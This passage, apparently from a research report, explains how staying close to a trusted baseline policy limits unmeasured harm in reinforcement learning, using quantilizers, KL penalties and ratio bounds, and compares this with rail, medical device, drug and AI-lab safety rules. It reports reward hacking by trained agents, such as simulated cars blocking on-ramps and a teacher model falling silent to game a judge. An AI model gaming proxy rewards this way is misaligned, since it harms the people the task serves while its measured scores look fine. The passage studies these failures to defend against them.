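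A better reference policy may be available even without a fixed limit. The heart hospital could compare a new policy's results with those of a hospital that refers both groups equally, or with those of its own practice after correcting the referrals. The shielded baseline of Galesloot and colleagues is another example. But the hospital has to know how such a reference would perform on its own patients, and its logs may contain little evidence about that.

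An agent can also learn from a flawed baseline without treating it as the standard. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies* (Yang, Rosca and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm that repeats three steps. It changes the policy to increase its reward, pulls it back to within a set distance of the baseline, and then moves it to the nearest policy that keeps the estimated cost under a fixed cap. The cap takes priority when it conflicts with staying close to the baseline. If the cost has risen or the reward has fallen since the previous round, the algorithm increases the permitted distance from the baseline.

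On five control tasks, including driving and traffic management, their method earned 40% more reward on average than rival methods, with a tenth of the violations. But it learns by trial and error, so a hospital that has only logs could not use it directly.

When the baseline is unsafe, returning "No Solution Found" is harmful too, because it leaves the same policy in place. The hospital then needs another option, such as having a doctor choose the dose whenever the patient is ill.

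## Does staying close to the baseline limit unknown harms?

A new policy can earn at least as much as the baseline while behaving differently, as the early-discharge policy did when it increased readmissions that the hospital could not see. Limiting how far the new policy's behavior can depart from the baseline's can reduce such harms, including ones nobody has thought of, but whether it does depends on how one measures the departure.

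### A bound on harms nobody has named

Divide the probability of a complete trajectory under the new policy by its probability under the baseline. This is the likelihood ratio that served as a weight in the held-back test. Suppose it is at most β for every trajectory τ that could occur, and let H(τ) be the harm done in that trajectory, which is never negative. Then

average harm under the new policy = Σ P_new(τ)·H(τ) ≤ Σ β·P_base(τ)·H(τ) = β × average harm under the baseline

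The proof assumes only that the harm H is never negative, so it holds even if H appears in neither the reward nor the logs.

In the discharge example, readmissions rose from 4% to 7%. With β = 1.5, no permitted policy could have raised them above 6%. At 20 points per readmission, the baseline does 0.8 points of harm per patient, so ΔH could be at most 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 points. If readmissions were the only unmeasured harm, any permitted policy that gained 0.5 points of return would be a real improvement.

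The bound is strong for harms that the baseline rarely causes and weak for common ones, because β multiplies the harm the baseline does. An unsafe baseline therefore gives a loose limit. A lost benefit also has to count as a harm. If nurses phone half of all patients after discharge, the harm is not getting a call, and β = 2 allows that harm to rise from 50% of patients to 100%.

The bound also requires the true ratio, and a hidden confounder can make the recorded ratio wrong. In the earlier example of unrecorded exercise, the logs show the lower insulin dose on half of all days. A controller that chooses the dose by tossing a coin each morning matches those recorded probabilities, so its recorded ratio is 1 and the bound appears to rule out any increase in harm. But the time outside the target range would rise from 3.35 to 4.75 hours a day, because the coin gives the lower dose on 50% of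 rest days, whereas the patient took it on only 10% of them.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* (2016) is a rule for choosing actions that keeps this ratio bounded. MIRI, the research institute where she worked, explains the rule in its announcement *New paper* (2015). The quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as one based on how likely a person is to take each action. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, each action in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely as before, and the others are never chosen. The expected harm from the quantilizer is therefore at most ten times that from the base distribution. With q = 0.01, the factor is 100.

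Suppose one in 10,000 of the treatment plans a doctor might write harms the patient but gets the highest score because of a flaw in the scoring. A program that maximizes the score always chooses that plan, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses it one time in 1,000.

Taylor also showed that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way. A simple way to approximate it is to draw ten plans from the base distribution and use the one with the best score. A plan can be chosen only if it is among the ten, so its probability rises by a factor of at most ten.

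The protection depends on the base distribution, and MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions. It assumes an unknown, non-negative cost whose average under the reference policy is limited, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm that needs a finite model of the environment. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter calls training a quantilizer an open problem for large learned systems.

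### Small departures over many steps

A limit on each action is much weaker than the same limit on a whole trajectory. If every action may become twice as likely, a trajectory of ten actions may become 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely, and a one-in-a-million harm may become about one in a thousand. Keeping the ratio within 2 over a month's 90 insulin doses, with the same limit on every dose, would require a limit of about 1.008 per dose. The controller could instead copy the baseline at 89 meals and double the probability of one dose at the remaining meal.

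SPIBB has no such limit. Suppose doctors send 5% of a certain kind of patient home on the second day, and twenty years of records contain thousands of these early discharges. If early discharge has the best estimated return, SPIBB can raise its probability from 0.05 to nearly 1, a ratio of almost 20 in one decision. Any unrecorded harm that comes only from early discharge then rises almost twentyfold.

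More data let SPIBB move further from the baseline, even though the data provide no information about unknown harms. A guarantee about return therefore doesn't ensure low impact, even when the algorithm copies much of the baseline.

*Deep SPI* does limit the ratio, keeping each action's probability between 2 − C and C times its previous value, for some C between 1 and 2. With C = 1.2, one update can raise early discharge from 5% to at most 6%. But the next update starts from the new policy, and after twenty updates early discharge can reach about 90%. The paper proves that such a series of updates converges to the highest possible *measured* return if there are finitely many states and actions and their values are exact. Only a limit measured from a fixed baseline restricts the total change, as with slack that accumulates over repeated updates.

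### Choosing the limit from data

*Conformal Policy Control* chooses β from data, based on how much recorded harm the user will accept. The user supplies a reference policy, which the method assumes is safe enough, and a second policy optimized for reward by any method. The user also sets a risk tolerance α, the largest acceptable average loss, where "loss" means a recorded harm.

For each action, the method takes the smaller of the optimized policy's probability and β times the reference policy's probability, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In an invented example, the loss is a complication, which occurs in 10% of patients discharged early, 2% of those discharged at the usual time and 1% of those discharged late.

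| Policy | Early | Usual | Late | Complications | Largest ratio to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5% | 80% | 15% | 2.3% | 1 |
| β = 0.2 | 9% | 82% | 9% | 2.6% | 1.8 |
| β = 0.5 | 20% | 72% | 8% | 3.5% | 4 |
| β = 1 | 33% | 60% | 7% | 4.6% | 6.7 |
| β = 2 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 6.0% | 10 |
| Optimized | 90% | 9% | 1% | 9.2% | 18 |

To calibrate β, the method begins with a near-copy of the reference policy and raises β in steps. At each step, it estimates the average loss by reweighting the reference policy's records. It also adds one imaginary case with the worst possible loss and a very large weight, to allow for a patient not in the records. It stops when the estimate exceeds α and keeps the previous β. If α is 4% and there are enough records that the imaginary case has little effect, the hospital gets β = 0.5.

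The last step, *rejection sampling*, produces actions with the right probabilities without computing the rescaling. The program draws an action from the reference policy and either uses it or draws again. At β = 0.5, it would keep 100% of the early discharges it drew, 22.5% of the usual ones, and 13% of the late ones. The actions it keeps have the probabilities in the table.

Rescaling makes the largest ratio differ from β. At β = 0.5, early discharge becomes four times as likely, so an unrecorded harm that comes only from early discharge could quadruple even though complications stay below 4%. A user who wants protection against unknown harms therefore needs to check the final ratio as well as β.

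The certificate covers only the recorded loss. If B is the largest possible loss, the average loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α)·ε

where ε measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if one calibration record were different. With B = 1, α = 0.04 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 8.8%, more than twice the declared tolerance. The theorem also requires exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the experiments used approximations. And because the guarantee is only an average, the paper describes it as less informative for individual decisions.

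In one of their three main experiments, the researchers filtered the claims in a language model's answers to medical questions. They kept the share of false claims at or below the target and retained at least as many true claims as rival methods did. This experiment tested a related procedure for setting a confidence threshold and did not limit a policy's ratio.

In another experiment, a program chose which records to learn from in datasets on robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare use. The method kept the rate of forbidden choices at the 20% target while prediction errors fell, in some cases below those of the unrestricted program.

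In the remaining experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic problem modeled on the design of biological molecules. Without the method, more than 80% of its proposals broke the problem's rules. With a tolerance above 60%, the method slightly improved the results, probably because the program wasted fewer attempts.

These experiments support the claim that the method can control a recorded loss, but none of them measured harms that the loss left out.

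### When the limit is an average

Developers of language models usually limit departures from the original model with a penalty on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. This is the average, under the new policy, of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The training maximizes

average reward − λ × KL(new policy, base policy)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy for this objective by setting its derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to add up to 1. The result is

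new probability of an answer ∝ base probability × exp(reward / λ)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the base model as a prior belief that the reward updates. This update sets no fixed cap on the ratio of an output's probability under the tuned model to its probability under the base model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the ratio can't exceed e^(1/λ), where λ is the weight on the KL penalty. That limit is about 7 for λ = 0.5 but about 22,000 for λ = 0.1. If rewards have no upper limit, neither does the ratio.

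A limit on an average can permit a very large increase in a rare harm. If the ratio is at most 2 for every trajectory, all the other limits in this table hold, but none of them ensures that every ratio is at most 2. Chi-squared divergence is the ratio's average under the new policy, minus 1. Total variation distance is the largest change in the probability of any event.

| Limit on whole trajectories | Highest permitted probability of a one-in-a-million harm |
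|---|---|
| Ratio at most 2 | 2 in a million |
| Chi-squared divergence at most 1 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| KL divergence at most 0.69 | about 1 in 15 |
| Total variation distance at most 0.5 | about 1 in 2 |

Optimizing for reward favors using this freedom if the harmful trajectories earn a high reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the measured reward as the true value plus an error. If the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential, some policies get an arbitrarily high measured reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the baseline.

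Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t². A policy could produce errors above a million once in 10,000 answers, instead of the baseline's once in a trillion. This would raise its average measured reward by at least 100 points at a KL divergence of about 0.002. If the probability were e^(−t) instead, gaining 100 points would require a KL divergence of about 95.

As the divergence shrinks to zero, these policies end up with about the same true value as the base model, if the true value is not heavy-tailed. So "catastrophic" in the title means that the policy completely fails to improve, and it need not be worse than the base model. But the mathematics also applies if the harm is heavy-tailed. A policy could then do arbitrarily great average harm with almost no KL divergence, whereas a ratio cap would still limit the harm to β times the baseline's.

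Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true value are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. The scores from two open-source reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for answers with unusually high scores, and found that a policy that gave the best of these 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points at a divergence of more than 13. Heavy tails therefore don't appear to be a problem for those two models, and bounding the reward prevents the failure that heavy tails can cause. However, the researchers think the independence assumption probably fails in practice.

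### A reference that is only an imitation

The trusted policy is usually a person's, but the program can compare its policy only with an imitation of that person. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why the difference matters. Suppose a doctor never takes a certain harmful action, but the imitation gives it a small probability because the data don't rule it out. A policy identical to the imitation then has zero KL divergence from the imitation but infinite KL divergence from the doctor.

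Hard ratio limits and quantilizers have the same weakness. If the imitation takes the harmful action once in 10,000 cases, β = 10 allows it once in 1,000. The doctor never takes that action, so the same limit applied to the doctor's own rate would rule it out.

The problem is worst in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal Bayesian imitator, which gives weight to every computable explanation of the demonstrations, and more weight to simpler ones. When something happens for the first time, the data can't distinguish "the person goes on as before" from "the person now switches to maximizing the reward". The second explanation takes only a little longer to write down, so the imitator must give it some weight. A reward-seeking program can therefore incur a single KL penalty for making the switch and then pursue reward freely. The size of the penalty depends on how simple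 the reward and the unprecedented event are, not directly on the amount of training data. More data help only as simple events stop being unprecedented, which happens extremely slowly.

Their experiment used Mixtral, an openly available language model, as the base policy. A program played a teacher in a conversation and earned a reward when another model judged that the student's replies sounded positive. Its total KL budget for the conversation was 10 or 20 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half a point, so silence produced a steady reward. The program used much of its budget on the first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the budget.

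With 10 nats, it managed this only some of the time. Another language model judged the teacher better than the base model's version in 15.3% of comparisons at 10 nats and 11.3% at 20. Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as high a proportion of empty messages, even though the average divergence per word was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence. The same accumulation over steps weakens a limit on each action's ratio.

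The theory concerns an imitator that nobody can build. The experiment showed that a program can redirect a real imitator towards simple behaviour that the people it imitates would hardly ever display, but it didn't test the theory's claim that policies with nearly the highest reward are simple.

The paper doesn't recommend replacing KL divergence with total variation distance. It proves that an agent optimized under a limit on total variation distance raises the probability only of actions that maximize the measured objective, even when the reference is the trusted person's actual policy. A KL limit at least rules out any action that is impossible under the reference.

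The proposed remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any sufficiently plausible model of the person. It asks for help the rest of the time. With high probability, the imitator is never more likely than the person to take a given action, so a KL limit measured from it is at least as strict as one measured from the person. The same would be true of a ratio limit. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and it needs a person available to answer.

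### Where the actions lead

Small differences in action can also add up to large differences in a patient's condition. *Correlated Proxies* trained insulin controllers in a simulator with a measured reward that prioritized reducing the cost of insulin, while the true reward was the patient's health. At any given glucose level, one controller gave only slightly smaller doses than the base policy, but the repeated reductions took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

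The researchers therefore compare *occupancy measures*, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each combination of state and action. They assume that the measured and true rewards have a correlation of r under the base policy. With gains in standard deviations of each reward under that policy, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (measured gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²))

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. Suppose r = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25. The subtraction is then 0.3, so a measured gain of 0.5 ensures a true gain of at least 0.25, while a measured gain of 0.2 ensures nothing.

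This connects staying close to the baseline with Premise 3, because the true reward includes unmeasured harms. But to use it as a guarantee, the user has to know r, which depends on those same harms. A high correlation is also weak evidence about situations that the base policy almost never reaches, where the protection comes from the divergence term.

Experiments tested the idea on five simulated tasks, in which an AI system learned by trial and error. The table gives the median true reward across five runs, in thousands for the traffic and insulin tasks. In the chatbot task, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward.

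| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

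Without a penalty, every program did worse than the base policy on the true reward. In the traffic task, for example, where the measured reward was average speed, the program's cars blocked highway on-ramps so that traffic already on the highway could move freely. Limiting where the actions led worked better than limiting the actions themselves in all four tasks where the two differ. The two limits are the same for a chatbot that gives a single answer.

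This is good evidence that closeness can reduce unmeasured harm, but the figures are for each method at the penalty strength that scored best on the *true* reward, and a hospital couldn't choose the strength that way. The occupancy methods also performed well over a wider range of strengths, so a poor choice matters less with them.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework. Calibration like that in *Conformal Policy Control* could replace guesswork about how strong a limit should be, but only for harms that appear in the records.

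### Doing nothing as the reference

*Correlated Proxies* lists impact regularization as another approach to unintended harm. An impact measure penalizes an agent for the changes it makes to the world, which are often measured against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. This baseline suits a new household robot, which has no earlier policy to compare with. It also doesn't inherit the flaws of an existing practice.

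For an insulin controller, doing nothing means giving no insulin. Suppose this would leave the patient outside the target range for all 24 hours of the day, and the present controller reduces that to six. A new controller that reduces it to five differs from the present one by one hour and from inaction by 19. A penalty on the difference from inaction would count most of the good the controller does as impact.

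The ratio bound doesn't work with this reference either, because a policy of doing nothing gives every other action a probability of zero. Any other action then has an infinite ratio, so the bound permits only doing nothing. An impact measure has to compare outcomes instead, and someone has to choose which features of the world to compare. If the measure tracks only glucose and hospital visits, it will miss a controller that leaves patients exhausted. The ratio bound limits that harm even if nobody lists it, as long as the exhaustion depends on the trajectory.

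The choice of baseline can also change what an agent has reason to do later. Suppose a program treats a patient who would have died without it. If the baseline is inaction, the patient's survival counts as a change, and the program could reduce its penalty by stopping the treatment. If the baseline is a hospital that would have saved the patient anyway, survival is not a change. But if the hospital's current controller overdoses ill patients, a policy that stays close to it may keep doing so, whereas every overdose would count as impact if the baseline were inaction.

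## How has "at least as good as what exists" fared in other fields?

A hospital that compares a new policy with an old one has to choose the old policy and decide how much worse the new one may be. Regulators of trains, medical devices and drugs have made the same decisions for decades. Many of their rules also cover whether the reference itself has to be safe, which the SPI inequality leaves open.

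### French trams, metros and trains

In France, a new or modified tram or metro system must be *globalement au moins équivalent* (GAME), or "globally at least equivalent". By decree, its overall level of safety for passengers, staff and third parties must at least match the existing level or that of comparable systems. *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from STRMTG, the state's technical service for guided transport, explains this requirement. *Mixing mainline and urban systems* (Boucault, 2018) describes the same principle as the limit on acceptable risk for main-line railways.

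The rule allows no loss of safety, but STRMTG considers a purely quantitative demonstration unsuitable for a whole transport system because too many factors matter. Engineers instead work through a list of possible accidents, such as derailments, fires and collisions with pedestrians, and justify the protection against each.

"Globally" means a weakness in one part of the system can be offset by a strength in another, within limits. A project may not offset a higher risk of collective accidents, such as derailments, with a lower risk of individual ones, such as a train hitting a pedestrian. A similar rule for insulin controllers would reject the candidate that tripled severe events while improving ordinary months. A project also may not count the lives saved when people leave their cars for the new tram, because roads are so much more dangerous that counting those lives would let tram safety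 decline.

The project's developers may propose an existing system as the reference, but they can use it only if the state's inspectors accept it. It must have run for at least two years without an accident or near-accident that revealed a safety defect. It must be of the same type, so a metro cannot serve as the reference for a tram. If standards have risen since engineers designed the reference, the developers have to deal with each difference or justify it. STRMTG adds that matching an unsatisfactory system can never be enough to put a new one into service.

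Two years is a short time to observe rare accidents. A system with no accidents in two years could still have an underlying rate of up to about 1.5 a year, at 95% confidence. Near-accidents are more informative because they are more common. But the requirement to meet current standards probably does more than the two-year record to exclude a bad reference system.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) lets a company making a significant change to a railway choose among three ways to show that the change is acceptable: comparing it with a reference system, following a recognized code of practice, or estimating the risk explicitly. An independent assessor checks the work. A reference system must have similar functions and operating conditions. It must also have proved acceptably safe in use, and "would therefore still qualify for approval" in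 the country concerned.

That last condition is Premise 4, that the baseline's conduct is acceptable. The regulation defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". This is an absolute standard, and a comparison can show that it is met only because someone has already found the reference acceptable.

The regulation also addresses drift. A company deciding whether a change is significant has to count all safety-related changes to the same part of the railway since the last full assessment. Ten small changes can therefore trigger an assessment that none would have triggered alone.

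France no longer has a separate article on the "globally at least equivalent" principle (GAME) for main-line railways. EPSF's *Arrêté du 9 décembre 2021* (2023), a guide from the French rail safety authority, explains that the article had become redundant because higher-ranking laws already required safety not to decline. When a company uses an explicit risk estimate instead of a comparison, the principle still sets a minimum standard for the tables that define acceptable combinations of frequency and severity.

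All this shows how to write a careful comparative rule. It isn't evidence about how many accidents the rule has prevented.

### Medical devices and their ancestors

In the United States, most medical devices reach the market through a process called 510(k). The manufacturer names an earlier device, the *predicate*, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears the new device if it finds the two "substantially equivalent". The more demanding route, premarket approval, requires clinical data.

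The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to review the 510(k) process, which clears new medical devices by comparing them with earlier ones, called predicates. *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), the resulting report, found that all chains of predicates lead back to devices that were already on sale when Congress began regulating them in 1976, and that nobody had systematically assessed whether those devices were safe or effective. A finding of equivalence therefore means only that the new device is as safe and effective as its predicate. The Institute concluded that 510(k) could not become a proper evaluation of safety as long as the standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device.

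Since 1990 the FDA has been able to ask for clinical evidence when a new device's technology differs from its predicate's. From 2005 to 2007, about 15% of the submissions it decided on for medium- and high-risk devices involved new technology, and it found 99.5% of those submissions substantially equivalent to their predicates.

The FDA cleared the DePuy ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, in 2008, and DePuy later recalled it because many patients needed further surgery. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its history in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013) and found 95 different devices among its ancestors. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), a summary by a professional society, describes two faults in that ancestry.

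The line of predicates, the earlier devices used for comparison, went back to three hip implants from before 1976 that surgeons had long since stopped using. Those three had needed repeat surgery far more often than other hip implants. At the time, the FDA had to accept an otherwise eligible predicate unless the agency or a court had ordered it off the market, so a device that its maker had withdrawn voluntarily still counted. The European railway rule, by contrast, bars the use of a reference that would no longer qualify for approval.

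The second was that the implant resembled its predicates in three features, but no earlier device had combined all three. STRMTG allows different references for different parts of a transport system, but it also requires evidence that the parts work safely together. The same rule would have required evidence that the hip implant's three features were safe in combination.

Long chains of small changes are common enough to have a name, "predicate creep". *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* uses the term for repeated clearances in which each device differs slightly from the last, for example in its materials or power source. A chain may start from very little evidence. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* identifies 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each, and the public FDA records contain no clinical data for any of the 11.

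The harm done by the 510(k) process is harder to measure. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review, reports that 80 of the 113 most serious recalls in 2005–2009 (71%) were of 510(k) devices, but these devices also far outnumber the others. In 2003–2007 the FDA reviewed 13,199 510(k) submissions for low- and medium-risk devices and 217 original applications for premarket approval. A later study, *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, followed devices from 2008 to 2017 and found higher recall rates among those that went through premarket approval, the stricter route.

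| Route | Recalled within nine years | Most serious class of recall within nine years |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 12.6% | 0.9% |
| Premarket approval | 32.0% | 5.8% |

These figures don't show that comparison works better than clinical trials, because premarket approval is meant for the riskiest devices. The Institute of Medicine also considered recalls a poor measure of safety. It found no public-health crisis and accepted that years of use give some confidence in the older devices. The main case against 510(k) is therefore that clearance gives patients little information about safety, and the hip implant shows that the consequences can be serious.

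The Institute of Medicine recommended replacing the 510(k) process, but it remains in place. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k)* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the main route to the American market. The FDA has made smaller changes. Citeline's *Standards, Not Predicates Emphasized In Finalized Alternative 510(k) Pathway* reports that manufacturers can choose to use agreed technical standards instead of comparing a device directly with a predicate, which brings the process closer to an absolute requirement.

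The FDA's 2023 draft guidance, *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification*, recommends choosing a predicate that has had no design-related recall. This would address the hip's first fault, but the advice isn't binding. The FDA told manufacturers that it was not changing the legal standard, and it has since put the draft on a list of guidance "under construction".

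### Drugs that only have to come close

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. Companies use such trials when it would be unethical to give some patients a placebo, or when the new drug has another advantage, such as fewer side effects. The permitted loss is called the margin, and it corresponds to the slack ζ.

The FDA's 2016 guidance on non-inferiority trials describes two steps for setting the margin. The first is to establish from past trials how much benefit over a placebo the existing drug reliably provides. The second is to decide how much of that benefit doctors could accept losing, which is often half. Suppose the existing drug reliably saves at least 10 more patients in 100 than a placebo does. With a margin of 5, a new drug passes only if the trial rules out that it saves 5 or more fewer patients in 100 than the existing drug. The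 new drug should then still save at least 5 more than a placebo.

The comparison with a placebo sets an absolute minimum, at least for effectiveness. This minimum depends on the *constancy assumption*, that the existing drug still works as well as it did in the earlier trials. If bacteria have become resistant to an old antibiotic, a new drug can match it and still be useless. A drug can also pass because the trial was run carelessly, since the two groups' results become more alike if many patients in both stop taking their tablets.

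If each new drug becomes the comparator for the next, the small losses allowed at each step can add up, an effect statisticians call *bio-creep*. With a margin of 5 at each step, the second new drug in the example could be no better than a placebo. The standard protection is to compare new drugs with the best-established treatment, or to shrink the margin when the comparator's own benefit is smaller.

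Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-creep in non-inferiority clinical trials*, simulated series of non-inferiority trials to see how often a useless drug would end up approved. This happened rarely, except when the constancy assumption failed, meaning that the comparison drug's effect had changed since earlier trials. One reason it was rare is that a drug that is worse than its comparator by the full margin allowed seldom passes the test. The result is reassuring about the statistics, but it identifies changing conditions as the main danger, and a simulation can't establish how often approved drugs have become gradually less effective in practice.

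Choosing the margin as in drug trials would make SPI more demanding. In the Wet Chicken benchmark, a rule that preserved half of the baseline's 8.8-point advantage over random paddling would cap the slack at 4.4 instead of 8, and SPIBB would need about 6.8 million visits to a state-action pair instead of about 2 million. SPI researchers often calculate the slack from a chosen visit threshold, which is like running a drug trial and then accepting whatever margin the data can support.

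### Automated vehicles and the drivers they replace

The obvious baseline for an automated car is a human driver, but some drivers are safer than others. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. The government chooses the baseline, and the wording allows no margin below it.

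Suppose careful drivers cover 90% of all miles and cause one injury per ten million miles, while drunk, tired or distracted drivers cover the other 10% and cause eleven. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2 injuries per ten million miles. An automated car that causes 1.5 injuries over that distance is safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one. If such cars replaced drivers of every kind equally, they would make the roads safer, meeting the second aim but not the first.

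A self-driving car that causes one injury per ten million miles is as safe as a careful driver, but if it mostly attracts people who used to take the train, it increases traffic and road injuries.

A careful driver is a better reference than an average one, and a hospital with fair referrals is a better reference than a biased one, because both leave out conduct that nobody would defend. But nobody has a ready-made record of how careful drivers perform. Crash statistics cover everyone who drives, so researchers have to decide whom to exclude. Excluding only drunk drivers sets a more lenient standard than also excluding those who were tired or speeding.

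Another objection is that keeping the 1.5-injury car off the road leaves more people to be hurt by human drivers. People defend replacing a bad policy with a less bad one on similar grounds. The objection is strongest if the car would replace the worst drivers.

France also applies GAME to automated road transport, but with a different reference. Under STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025), developers who use a comparison should normally compare their system with another automated system that has at least two years of good experience. They may not count the safety gained when passengers switch from ordinary road vehicles. The British Act's second aim, by contrast, concerns the effect on the roads as a whole.

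If no comparable automated system exists, the developers need a detailed risk analysis. They also have to analyse every route, because traffic, speeds and the mix of road users differ between streets. A good record in one town is not enough to approve the same vehicles in another. The same issue arises with the insulin controller when a manufacturer wants to use logs from one group of patients to justify a new rule for another.

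### When the reference is a competitor's release

Developers of the most capable AI models publish frameworks describing the safeguards they will apply when a model becomes dangerous enough, for example by being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Several of the 2025 versions allowed for *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds to what other developers' systems already pose.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

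The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in mid-2025 had a similar provision. Anthropic could lower its own safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones had passed a danger threshold or was about to, on the grounds that Anthropic would be adding little risk. In that case, it committed to acknowledging the overall level of risk and pressing the US government for regulation. Meta's February 2025 framework built the comparison into its thresholds, which depended on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic outcome.

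The argument for this standard is that withholding a second model prevents no attacks if the model gives attackers nothing new. Safeguards also have drawbacks, and a developer that keeps them after everyone can get the same help elsewhere may accept those drawbacks without protecting anybody. It may also lose customers to a less careful developer.

But OpenAI's provision applies when the reference is unsafe. French inspectors would refuse such a reference, and the European railway regulation excludes it. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the other developer doesn't solve this, because a company can be slightly more protective than a reckless competitor and still be reckless. The requirement not to increase overall risk meaningfully is stronger, but the company that wants to release the model also judges whether the requirement has been met.

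A new insulin rule replaces the old one, so the patient faces only the new rule's risk, but a new AI model usually joins the models already available. If the developer of an existing model later repairs it or bans a malicious user, that user can still switch to the new model. A model that is no worse than what exists can therefore still increase total risk. Each release can also become part of the baseline for the next, so small increases in risk can accumulate, as slack does over repeated policy updates.

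### Lessons for learned policies

The most useful rule researchers could borrow for SPI is that a reference must meet today's standards before anyone may use it. A hospital could apply this by checking that its current controller stays within a limit on severe events before comparing a new one with it.

Independent approval of the baseline and margin also applies to learned policies. A company that wants to install a learned policy could make the test easier by choosing a weak baseline or a large margin, and the theorem would still be correct. An assessor with nothing to gain from the new policy could set both before anyone sees the results, as a regulator can in a drug trial.

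The hip implant case is also evidence for monitoring after release. According to Ardaugh and colleagues, the Australian joint registry showed after nine months that the implant had a higher rate of repeat surgery than other conventional hips. A manufacturer can often restore an old dosing rule more easily than surgeons can undo an implant, but only if somebody is looking at the results.

Some faults of 510(k) apply less to SPI. Comparisons under 510(k) often rest on a device's design, with no clinical data, while an SPI method uses records of what happened to patients. Combining features that had only been used separately is also less of a problem for SPI, at least in theory. SPIBB mixes old and new behaviour, but its proof covers the return of the whole combined policy, as long as the states include everything that affects what happens next.

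In drug trials, researchers assign patients to treatments at random, which rules out hidden confounding, and observe the new drug in use. Most SPI methods lack these advantages, and a learned policy that passes a test on old logs has not yet been through such a trial. A hospital could run one before adopting the policy widely, fixing the margin in advance and counting severe events separately.
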